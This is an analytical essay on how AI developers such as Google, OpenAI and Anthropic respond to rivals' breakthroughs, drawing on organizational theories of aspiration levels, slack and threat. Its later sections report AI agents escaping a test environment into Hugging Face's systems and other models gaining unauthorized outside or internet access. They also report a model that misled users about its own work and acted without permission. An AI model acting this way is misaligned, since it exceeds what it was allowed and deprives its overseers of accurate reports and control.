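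Visible harm should restrain managers only if the firm bears some of the cost. Among the companies under the most pressure to meet forecasts, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states where employers paid high premiums for injury insurance, and more than 6% lower where unions were strong. They were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. The effect of legal institutions on suspected bribery in China also fits, because a bribe is a less attractive way to make up a shortfall in performance where a company is likely to end up in court.

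The evidence is weakest on who makes the decision. Greve's distinction between top managers and those below them is plausible, but his study observed only decisions made at the top. Wiengarten and colleagues found that larger shortfalls were associated with more breaches at firms with a single site, but not at firms with several. If distance from top managers were the main danger, we would expect the opposite. UCLA Anderson Review also describes a study in which workplaces that were easy to reach from headquarters normally had fewer violations, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet forecasts, which suggests that senior managers can pass that pressure on to the sites they visit.

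Taken together, the conditions imply that one airline could become more careful and more careless in the same bad year.

| | Replacing a model of aircraft after a crash | Shortening overnight maintenance checks |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of the danger | Everyone has heard about the crash | Few people outside the hangar know |
| Cost of an accident to those who decide | Could end the airline they run | Small or distant, as they see it |
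| Who decides | Top managers | Supervisors with a budget to meet |
| Effect on this quarter's profit | Expensive | Saves a little, which may be enough |
| Likely effect of a profit shortfall | More caution | More risk, especially if the shortfall is small |

Both kinds of decision affect an airline's accident record, so the same profit shortfall could improve one airline's record and worsen another's, depending on which kind changed more.

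## Which yardsticks AI developers compare themselves with

Researchers can estimate an airline's profit target from its past accounts. An AI developer's target is harder to estimate because many developers deliberately spend more than they earn, so a yearly loss doesn't show that their managers think they are failing. Until someone identifies a developer's aspiration level, slack and survival point, none of the theories predicts what that developer will do when a rival pulls ahead.

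Managers at AI developers might judge their performance by a rival's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), their number of users, their revenue or their own previous model. They may also watch how long their cash will last, though this measures how close the company is to failure more than how successful it is.

### Ahead on one measure and behind on another

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points, or about four months. The gap is similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The developer of the best open-weight model is therefore ahead of every other open-weight developer but well behind the overall leader.

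A developer's relative performance also depends on whether its managers compare it with domestic or foreign rivals. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier of the index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. The managers of the best Chinese developer could regard their company as first in China or as about half a year behind American developers.

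Users and revenue complicate the comparison further. Suppose an open-weight developer has just released a model that scores 152. Apart from the 8-point gap to the leader, the figures below are invented.

| Yardstick | Developer's result | Level for comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier models (running average) | 152 | 146.4 | 5.6 points above |
| Best other open-weight model | 152 | 149 | 3 points above |
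| Best model from any developer | 152 | 160 | 8 points below |
| Weekly users | 30 million | 20 million at its closest rival | 50% above |
| Yearly revenue | $400 million | $500 million in its own plan | 20% below |

Two researchers could apply the same theory correctly and reach different predictions. One who looked at users would expect the managers to be content, while one who compared the company's model with the best one from any developer would expect them to start searching for a solution.

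The measures also change at different speeds. A developer can publish benchmark scores on the day it releases a model, but customers may take months to switch suppliers. For the first few weeks after a rival's breakthrough, a developer may trail on benchmarks while its revenue is still growing. In threat-rigidity theory this would be a threat, because the harm to revenue has yet to happen. But if managers use the rival's score as their aspiration level, it would already be a shortfall. The "code red" alerts at Google and OpenAI suggest that managers sometimes do this.

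### When the leader is the yardstick

The top-ranked model on the index changes often. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive*, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for about a year until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. The median model stayed first for about seven weeks, and the longest lead lasted just over three months.

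The count may overstate how often developers lost the lead to a rival, because it tracks models, and a developer's new model sometimes overtakes its own earlier one. But only one developer can lead at a time, so if managers compare their company with the leader, nearly every developer is below its aspiration level nearly all the time.

This makes it hard to learn anything from a developer being behind when it took a risk. Suppose five developers each lead a fifth of the time, so each is behind 80% of the time. If one of them cut its safety testing short six times, we would expect it to have been behind about five of those times, even if its position had no effect on its decisions.

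Studying only the four weeks after each change of leader doesn't solve the problem. The 17 such periods could cover up to 68 of the roughly 120 weeks in Epoch AI's count, so more than half of all decisions might fall within them by chance alone.

A developer's own past performance has the opposite defect as a yardstick, because models keep improving and nearly every release beats an aspiration level drawn from earlier ones. Suppose the developer in the table had previously released models that scored 140, 144 and 148. If its aspiration level starts at 140 and the old level has a weight of 0.3, the aspiration level rises to 142.8 after the second model and 146.4 after the third. Each new model counts as a success by this measure, although the developer may never have come close to the leader.

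Managers probably use something in between. They may accept second or third place but not trailing the leader by more than three months. They may also expect each model to improve by as much as the last one did, so a gain of 4 points would disappoint them after a gain of 6. By either yardstick, the same developer would be above its aspiration level in some months and below it in others, and researchers could compare what it did in each. The meta-analysis that found no significant response among firms trailing the top performers also gives a weak reason to doubt that most managers compare their company with the leader.

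### Cash, chips and investors

Suppose one developer has $6 billion in cash and loses $250 million a month, so its money will last 24 months. Another has $600 million and loses $100 million a month, so its money will last six. A rival then releases a better model, and each developer loses customers worth $50 million a month. The first now has 20 months of cash left and the second has four.

The second developer may be in more trouble than this suggests, because it needs new investors within four months and they can see the same benchmark scores. If they decide that the rival has won, the developer will run out of cash when those four months end. For a company that depends on investors, a rival's breakthrough can therefore push it below its aspiration level and closer to failure at the same time. To separate the two effects, researchers need to compare developers with similar benchmark gaps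 but very different amounts of cash.

A large, profitable company can pay for years of losses in its AI division, so the company is far from its survival point. It could still close the division or replace its head, though, and the managers who decide on a release may focus more on their own survival than on the company's.

Computing power is a separate kind of slack from cash, because a developer with billions in the bank may still be unable to get more chips quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. At that rate, a developer that uses 10,000 chips to run such models needs another 2,000 to monitor them. If it has no spare chips, it must take them from research or from paying customers.

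### Choosing a flattering yardstick

Managers can also deal with a shortfall by changing what they compare themselves with. In *Self-Enhancement and Learning from Performance Feedback* (2012), Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia argued that poor results threaten managers' view of themselves as competent. To protect that view, managers may decide afterwards that a different goal matters more, describe the original goal so vaguely that almost any result would meet it, or imagine how much worse things could have been. If they persuade themselves that they haven't failed, they see no need to search for a solution.

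For example, if a developer loses its lead on coding tests, its managers might decide that low prices were always more important. They could then ignore their standard for coding without lowering it, whereas in the running-average formula, poor results gradually lower the aspiration level.

Audia, Brion and Greve (2015), in *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance*, tested part of the argument in experiments. Compared with people trying to assess themselves accurately, people in a self-enhancing frame of mind were more likely to choose comparison organizations that performed worse and were less similar to their own. IESE, a business school, gives the example of a car company's chief executive who compares the company with makers of household appliances. It also notes that most managers choose similar organizations,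 so flattering comparisons are worth checking for but are not the norm.

AI developers can measure themselves by dozens of benchmarks, as well as by price, users, revenue, safety and benefit to humanity. Audia's remark in Tuck School of Business' *The Self-Enhancement Bias and Why We Should Expect Rigidity After Failure* that "having too many goals can make corporations less accountable" seems to apply well to them.

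A company whose managers judge its performance too favorably may look rigid from outside, because it carries on as before. But managers who feel threatened would also be expected to centralize control and cut costs, which managers who think they are doing well have no reason to do.

A researcher could look for flattering comparisons in launch announcements. Suppose a developer published scores on ten benchmarks when it launched its last model, and a rival has since beaten it on five of them. If the developer's next announcement leaves out four of those five but only one of the other five, the developer has probably chosen its benchmarks to look good.

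Dropping lost benchmarks from advertising wouldn't by itself show that the managers had fooled themselves. Companies advertise their strengths whatever their managers believe, and developers have a legitimate reason to drop a benchmark once every leading model gets nearly full marks on it. Board reports and executives' bonus targets would be better evidence. If the lost benchmarks disappeared from those too, and the company didn't change its research plans or release dates, that would fit Jordan and Audia's argument. If the reports and bonus targets kept those benchmarks and managers reorganized the laboratories, the company changed the yardstick in its advertising to appeal to customers.

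Outsiders rarely see such documents, but embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access like an employee's, might. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with some.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Two developers have written rivals into their safety policies, which gives outsiders direct evidence of at least one comparison that managers intend to make.

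OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The "Marginal risk" clause allows OpenAI to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so, and must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

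Fortune (2025) summarized this clause as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, because it applies only if the rival's safeguards are also weaker than those OpenAI has committed to.

OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own precautions can achieve. If criminals can already get dangerous help from another company's model, blocking that help in OpenAI's model does less good. OpenAI says the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

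The weak point is the judgment about overall risk. Suppose a rival's model has created a 10% yearly chance of a severe attack, and OpenAI estimates that relaxing its own safeguards would add half a percentage point. OpenAI might reasonably judge that increase too small to matter, but ten developers who each made the same judgment would together add about 5 percentage points.

The clause uses a rival's safeguards as the yardstick, so it works like a social aspiration level for safety, one that can fall when a competitor behaves badly. OpenAI's grounds for using it don't depend on whether its models are ahead or behind.

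A rival's conduct can also matter when this clause isn't used. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for a release are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other developers' models already create. Only the "Marginal risk" clause requires OpenAI to acknowledge a change publicly, so outsiders might not learn that a rival had influenced an ordinary decision.

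In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it announced that it would revise the framework for two reasons, both concerning its own models rather than a rival's. Its AI agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that its next model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

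Anthropic's rule, by contrast, depends on its position relative to competitors. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain that the company had previously committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause under the new policy if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

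The company argues in its policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The change was less abrupt than it looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic author who takes significant responsibility for the new policy points out that earlier versions already let the company withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. It described its April changes to the text as minor, and it kept an appendix with the same title in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

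A rule that requires a significant lead will seldom apply if the lead is measured by Epoch AI's index, where the median model stays on top for seven weeks. Managers could use another measure, such as revenue or models they haven't released, and the choice might determine whether they have to pause. Managers who don't want to pause have a reason to see their company as level with its rivals, even while they tell investors that it is ahead. This is the reverse of the temptation Jordan and Audia described. Comparing what a company tells different audiences in the same month would be a good way to check whether this happens.

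Amodei writes that Anthropic can do more to move other developers towards safer practices when it is the leading company, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. If Anthropic's managers believe this, losing the lead means falling short on two goals, because it weakens both their commercial position and their influence on safety. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's racing leads others to race too, and that Anthropic could, by Amodei's admission, set an example from second place.

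Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that he announced in November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Both statements are a chief executive's account of his own company, although outsiders would notice if the new models came out anyway. The pause doesn't show which yardstick Anthropic's managers were using, because they may have thought their lead was large enough to allow it, or they may have been willing to pause without a lead. Pausing releases is also a smaller sacrifice than pausing development.

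### Predictions for two developers

The predictions below assume that a rival has just made a breakthrough and that managers compare their company with that rival rather than switch to a more flattering yardstick. The well-funded developer has spare chips and enough cash for several years, while the cash-constrained one needs new money within months.

Studying only well-funded developers would tell us little about which of the four views is right, because three of them predict that these developers will usually take more business risk. Cash-constrained developers would be a better test. It would also help to know who makes decisions, since only threat-rigidity theory predicts that control will move to top managers.

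| View | Well-funded developer | Cash-constrained developer | When safety risk would rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortfall makes firms take more risk | Tries quick improvements first, then bolder projects if the gap remains | The same, since closeness to failure plays no part in the prediction | When shorter testing looks like an easy way to close the gap |
| A threat makes firms rigid | Changes little if managers feel safe; otherwise centralizes control and keeps building the kind of model it knows | Centralizes control, cuts research and falls back on its usual products | When releasing early is the routine, or when testing is cut to save money |
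| Distance from failure decides | Takes more risk as the gap widens | Takes less risk, unless only a gamble could save it | When managers want to catch up and don't expect an accident to sink the company |
| Trailing competitors gamble because it pays | Gambles if it could regain the lead and the prize is worth the cost | Takes cheap gambles that could win, or leaves the race | When skipping tests could win the race and outsiders would bear most of the harm |

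## What AI developers did after a rival's breakthrough

Google was one of the most profitable companies in the world when OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so it resembles the well-funded developer in these predictions. OpenAI was losing money when DeepSeek's R1 and Google's Gemini 3 came out, so it is closer to the cash-constrained developer, although investors have kept funding it so far. The two companies' responses provide a rough test of the four views.

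The same questions apply to every episode. On which measure had the company fallen behind, and how much slack did it have? What did managers speed up, cut or centralize? Did they change how they handled safety?

### Google after ChatGPT

A January 2023 New York Times report, reprinted in Deccan Herald, described ChatGPT as possibly the first notable threat in decades to Google's $149 billion search business. Any loss of revenue was still to come, but Google already lacked a chatbot that the general public could use.

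Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red". Less than two weeks after ChatGPT came out, a council of senior executives met to discuss the company's AI projects. Pichai also invited back Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had given up their daily roles in 2019. They reviewed the AI strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to add chatbot features to search. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. It opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March and merged its two main AI laboratories in April.

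Decisions moved to the top of Google, as threat-rigidity theory predicts, but its managers did not fall back on their usual practice. Google had already built a chatbot called LaMDA and offered it to only a few people. Companies had been cautious with this technology because it sometimes produced false, racist or sexist statements.

LaMDA makes this episode unusually informative, because researchers usually cannot tell whether a shortfall made managers search harder or made them more willing to take risks. Google's managers already had a chatbot and had chosen not to release it widely, so the main change after November 2022 was in their willingness to take the risk. Prospect theory predicts such a change, but so does plain calculation, because ChatGPT had shown that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes. Releasing one therefore looked like a better bet than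 it had a month earlier.

Google also cut about 12,000 jobs in January. Pichai wrote that the cuts would align staff with the company's highest priorities. But they followed a pandemic hiring spree and came amid fears of a slowing economy, so they are weak evidence that ChatGPT made Google conserve resources.

The evidence on safety is more direct. In a slide presentation, Google made accuracy and safety priorities for the search demonstration. For other products it set what the newspaper called a lower bar, and would try to curb hateful, dangerous or misleading output rather than prevent it. The newspaper reported that Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing AI. Under a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", Google pushed the employees who check products for fairness and ethics to approve them sooner. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote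 on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful.

A review can become faster without becoming weaker. Suppose a review takes 15 working days, with five for tests and ten waiting in a queue. Managers could cut the total to 12 days by hiring more reviewers, which would shorten the wait to seven days and keep every test. They could also reach 12 days by skipping three days of tests, and an outsider would see the same release date. The Green Lane is therefore evidence of haste, while the lower bar and the recalibration are evidence of a weaker standard because they concern what a product has to achieve to pass.

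This episode is the clearest example here of a developer accepting more safety risk after a rival's success. But the presentation only describes what Google intended to do, and the harms in question were mostly offensive or false text. Google also stayed more careful with search, where a mistake would have been most visible and would have hurt its main business.

### OpenAI after DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1 on January 20, 2025, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model at a much lower price. OpenAI had fallen behind on price, and arguably on openness, but not clearly on ability. A week later, Altman praised what DeepSeek could deliver for the money, wrote that OpenAI would obviously produce much better models, and said it would bring some releases forward.

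On January 31, OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, and let people use it for free. On January 17, three days before R1 appeared, Altman had thanked outside safety researchers for testing the model and said it would come out in about two weeks. R1 therefore cannot have cut that testing short and probably did not change the release date, although it may have influenced the decision to include free users.

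Altman also said after R1 that OpenAI needed a different approach to open source, and the company began preparing an open-weight model. It then postponed the release twice. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025) reports that in July 2025, a few days before the planned launch, Altman announced that OpenAI needed time for more safety tests and did not know how long they would take.

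The delay is evidence against the idea that developers rush out whatever a rival has made popular. It makes sense because managers in a hurry may still be careful about decisions they can't reverse. A company can switch off a chatbot that misbehaves but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

OpenAI's clause on rivals' safeguards also dates from 2025, but the reasons OpenAI gave for it were general, so the timing alone does not show that it was a response to DeepSeek.

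### OpenAI's "code red"

In December 2025, OpenAI declared its own "code red". *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs, 2025) summarizes an internal memo that the Wall Street Journal had seen. Google's new Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on several industry benchmarks, and Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. Anthropic was also winning business customers.

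OpenAI was still well ahead in number of users. ChatGPT had more than 800 million a week, and OpenAI's lead over Gemini would have looked larger if it had published a monthly figure, which would include people who open the app only once or twice a month. In his memo, Altman told employees that the company was doing well on many fronts, but he did not use that as a reason to ignore the benchmarks or Gemini's growth, whereas managers who choose flattering measures would be expected to do so.

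OpenAI had much less slack than Google. It was not yet profitable, relied on frequent fundraising, and had committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. It projected that it would need roughly $200 billion in yearly revenue by 2030 to make a profit.

Altman postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse. He encouraged employees to transfer temporarily to the ChatGPT team and set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving it. The aim was to make the chatbot faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions.

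Concentrating on the main product and dropping newer ventures is close to what threat-rigidity theory predicts. Postponing advertising fits less well. A company that wanted above all to conserve money would have hurried to sell advertisements, but OpenAI delayed that revenue to protect the quality of its chatbot. The daily call is ambiguous evidence for the theory, because it may have concentrated control at the top or simply helped several teams work on the same problem.

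OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. When Altman wrote the memo, he already expected a new reasoning model the following week, and he said it was ahead of Gemini in the company's internal tests. OpenAI could not have trained and tested a leading model in the ten days between the memo and the release, so the alarm did not prompt the development of GPT-5.2 and at most moved its release by a few days or weeks.

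The part of the memo most relevant to safety is its aim of having ChatGPT refuse fewer questions. That is an improvement if ChatGPT starts answering harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, but dangerous if it also starts explaining how to poison a neighbor. Jacobs mentions no tests that OpenAI dropped or shortened, so the "code red" shows that the company was in a hurry but not whether its safety work suffered.

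### US developers after Kimi K3

Moonshot, a startup in Beijing, released an open-weight model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Chinese AI model rivals ChatGPT, jolting Silicon Valley* (2026), it came first in one ranking of how well models code the parts of websites and apps that users see. It cost half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though it was the most expensive Chinese model so far. Overall, it seemed to be catching up with the best American models rather than passing them.

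American developers had therefore lost first place on one kind of task and faced a cheaper competitor on many others. It is hard to say whether their managers considered this a failure. Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, called the excitement an overreaction like the one to DeepSeek, but he also expected K3 to make it harder for Anthropic and OpenAI to earn revenue.

Managers might also have discounted K3's results. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and a third Chinese company of illicitly training their models on Claude's answers. The accusation may be correct, but managers who think a rival got a good result by copying can tell themselves that they have not really fallen behind.

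OpenAI released its GPT-6 family of models in early September. Later that month, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, its largest model. Releasing a cheaper model would be a sensible response to a cheap competitor, but developers also normally do this after releasing a large model, and OpenAI must have started work on GPT-6 before K3 came out.

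A bigger obstacle is that OpenAI had a serious safety incident in the same month. OpenAI slowed down in August, and the incident is a much better explanation than anything Moonshot did. If OpenAI had sped up instead, K3 would have been one plausible cause.

### How the four episodes fit the predictions

| | Google after ChatGPT | OpenAI after R1 | OpenAI after Gemini 3 | US developers after Kimi K3 |
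|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where they were behind | No chatbot open to the public | Price | Several benchmarks and growth in users | Price and one kind of coding |
| Slack | Very large profits | Dependent on investors | Dependent on investors | Varied by company |
| What sped up | More than 20 planned products | Some releases, according to Altman | Improvements to ChatGPT | No clear response |
| What managers cut or centralized | Founders returned to review strategy | No clear change | New products delayed, daily call | No clear response |
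| Safety procedure | Quicker reviews, lower bar for some products | No clear change | Fewer refusals as a goal | Stricter, but after safety incidents |

Problemistic search describes these reactions fairly well. In both "code red" episodes, managers looked for a solution close to the symptom. Google, which lacked a public chatbot, worked on chatbots, and OpenAI, whose chatbot was losing ground, worked on improving it. Neither company started with an irreversible gamble far from the problem, such as buying a competitor.

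The shifting-focus model seems to explain why the two companies responded differently. Google, which had huge profits, broadened its activities, while OpenAI, which needed investors, narrowed them. But Google also had to launch something new because it lacked a popular chatbot, whereas OpenAI already had the most popular one. Based on problemistic search, we would expect the same contrast even if both companies had had the same amount of cash.

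OpenAI's data-center commitments are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a lack of cash made its managers cautious. The commitments were an enormous business risk, and the reported changes of December 2025 did not include cutting them. Postponing a shopping agent saves little by comparison.

Contest theory also fits, though it could accommodate almost any response by these companies. Both were close enough to the front for a successful product to restore their position, and field evidence suggests that risk-taking peaks among competitors at that distance. To show that Google's response came from such a calculation, someone would have to know what Google thought a popular chatbot was worth and how likely it thought Bard was to succeed.

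### OpenAI slows down

The events of 2026 are harder to explain with most of these views. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Anthropic disclosed the same month that Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside organizations during tests.

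On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, its next large model. It said it would expand safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of such concerns.

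OpenAI also stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the company held back certain larger training runs for longer and restarted the biggest of them on August 28. It also shifted resources towards safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). OpenAI deactivated another unreleased model that had played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026).

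In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The company stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons. In tests, the model sometimes misled users about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual conference for software developers, where it has often launched products. Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet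 5.5, on the same day as the announcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

The sequence looks different with the company's releases beside the pauses.

| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| August | Some advanced training; parts of the work on Astra | |
| September 3 | Astra's strongest hacking abilities, except for a small group of testers | GPT-6 Astra, to a limited set of organizations first |
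| September 20 to October 1 | Training of its most capable models; GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Sol and Luna; GPT-6.1 Sol |
| October | | GPT-6 for ChatGPT users worldwide; GPT-6.1 Terra |

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI staggered Astra's release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so its customers still got a new model that week. By December 1, the company's price list also included GPT-6.2 Sol, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026).

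The pauses could still have mattered, because stopping training delays future models, and a company can go on releasing finished ones for months before customers notice. But the two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and OpenAI still released new families of models in April, July and September. Whatever its other effects, the slowdown did not reduce demand for OpenAI's models during 2026. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, the company's economists found that the average business user's weekly requests to its most advanced models rose 3.5 times between April and November.

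### Falling short on safety

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would be strong evidence against the idea that firms take more risks to catch up if the model could have closed the gap and OpenAI's managers believed they were behind. OpenAI clearly had such a model, which was better than its predecessors at finishing long tasks without help. Whether the managers thought they were behind is much less clear, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, and a company that has just launched its strongest model has less reason to gamble on the next one.

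OpenAI had also fallen short on safety. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra performed worse than its predecessor in two areas. On September 1, OpenAI had described that predecessor as its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that best followed people's intentions. The predecessor's performance works like a historical aspiration level for safety. Each better-behaved model raises the standard for the next, so a release that OpenAI might have accepted in the spring fell short in the autumn.

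Managers can give fixing a safety shortfall priority over competing if they think another accident would do the company lasting damage. Gaba and Greve proposed this to explain why less profitable airlines sold more aircraft after a crash. OpenAI's managers had reasons to think this way in September. The company was investigating a series of incidents, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

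"Survival" needs a slightly different meaning here. OpenAI had a great many customers and was in no obvious danger of running out of money that month, but it could lose permission to release its models. No amount of cash or spare chips would protect it from a court order. A developer can therefore be close to its survival point legally even when it is financially secure, and the usual measures of slack would not capture that risk.

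The timing somewhat supports the view that incidents, rather than legal pressure alone, caused the slowdown. Florida sued in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not announce a pause then. Both of its training pauses followed incidents. California sued OpenAI as a "public nuisance" in November (Farrell, 2026, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*), too late to explain what the company did in the summer.

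OpenAI could also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly for commercial reasons, since an assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as an unsafe one. An accountant who found that the model had claimed to check 200 invoices but checked only 50 would stop paying for it. The training pauses are better evidence of concern about safety, because stopping a training run does nothing to please current customers.

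OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra in its own tests, before outsiders had used the model. A company that cared only about its reputation might have released it and hoped nobody noticed the faults, or delayed it quietly and given a mundane reason. But OpenAI and Anthropic had just called for the industry to slow down, so announcing that it was holding the model back also helped OpenAI look consistent.

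Those calls may have made it easier to pause. In the AI race experiment, players tended to choose speed after their rival had done so, and developers could likewise slow down if they see each other doing so. But both companies had had their own incidents, so they may have been responding to the same problem rather than copying each other. A rival's call for restraint also did not prevent the launch of Sonnet 5.5.

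Anthropic also held back some work. It delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model in order to improve security, a spokesperson told Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. This was in addition to the pause in general releases that Amodei announced in November. Anthropic had by then sold shares to the public, and they fell below their initial price in early trading on the day Mills's article appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Pausing may become harder for Anthropic now that it can see how investors react to a delay within hours, though one day's trading doesn't show that this has happened.

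A pause in releases protects users but not necessarily anyone else. Many of the known incidents involved models that OpenAI never intended to release, and Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept an unreliable assistant away from the public, but agents could still escape from OpenAI's own computers, and the company planned to keep training the same underlying model for later releases. To reduce that danger, OpenAI had to change its training and testing, so it restricted internet access and monitored its agents more closely.

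Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most advanced unreleased models could be released safely, and some wanted training to stop. Researchers and employees feared that executives would put profits first. The fears of these anonymous sources suggest that the decisions of August and September did not end the debates, but they are not evidence that executives have put profits first. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

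OpenAI was evidently still competing. At the start of December, Altman told an Amazon conference that he expected AI progress to speed up again in 2027. ETV Bharat's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing known in the universe.

The 2026 pauses count against the claim that competition always pushes a developer to take more safety risk. They fit better with the idea that managers pursue safety as a separate goal and give it priority after a widely known accident. If accidents drive that priority, it would weaken after a year without one, as a railroad's managers might relax after several years without a serious crash. Because OpenAI may not have been behind when it slowed down, these events are little evidence of what a developer would do if it fell far behind and had had no recent accident.

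### Alarms that nobody reported

People remember these episodes because a company or the press reacted dramatically. By Epoch AI's count, the lead in AI changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026. Gemini 3 is the only one of the four breakthroughs that could be among those changes, because ChatGPT and Kimi K3 fall outside the period and R1 never led the index. At least 16 of the changes are therefore not among the episodes described here. Managers may have carried on as normal after most of them. If so, the "code red" episodes are a poor guide to what usually happens when a developer loses the lead.

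There is also no comparison group. Suppose OpenAI went from releasing a large model every 12 weeks to every nine after a rival overtook it. If Google, which was ahead, sped up by the same amount over the same months, then the whole industry had sped up and OpenAI's position made no difference. A proper test would compare developers that had just lost the lead with developers that had not, at the same time and with similar amounts of cash, but there are only a handful of leading developers. With so few, one chief executive's temperament could easily be mistaken for an effect of slack, and Altman ran OpenAI in every episode here that involved it.

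The most serious gap is in what outsiders can see. They know about the two "code red" episodes largely from leaked slides and a leaked memo, and about the pauses largely from OpenAI's own announcements. Leaks will tend to make developers look more frantic than they were, because employees have little reason to leak a memo saying that everything is going as planned. Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a test, so their announcements will tend to make them look more careful than they were.

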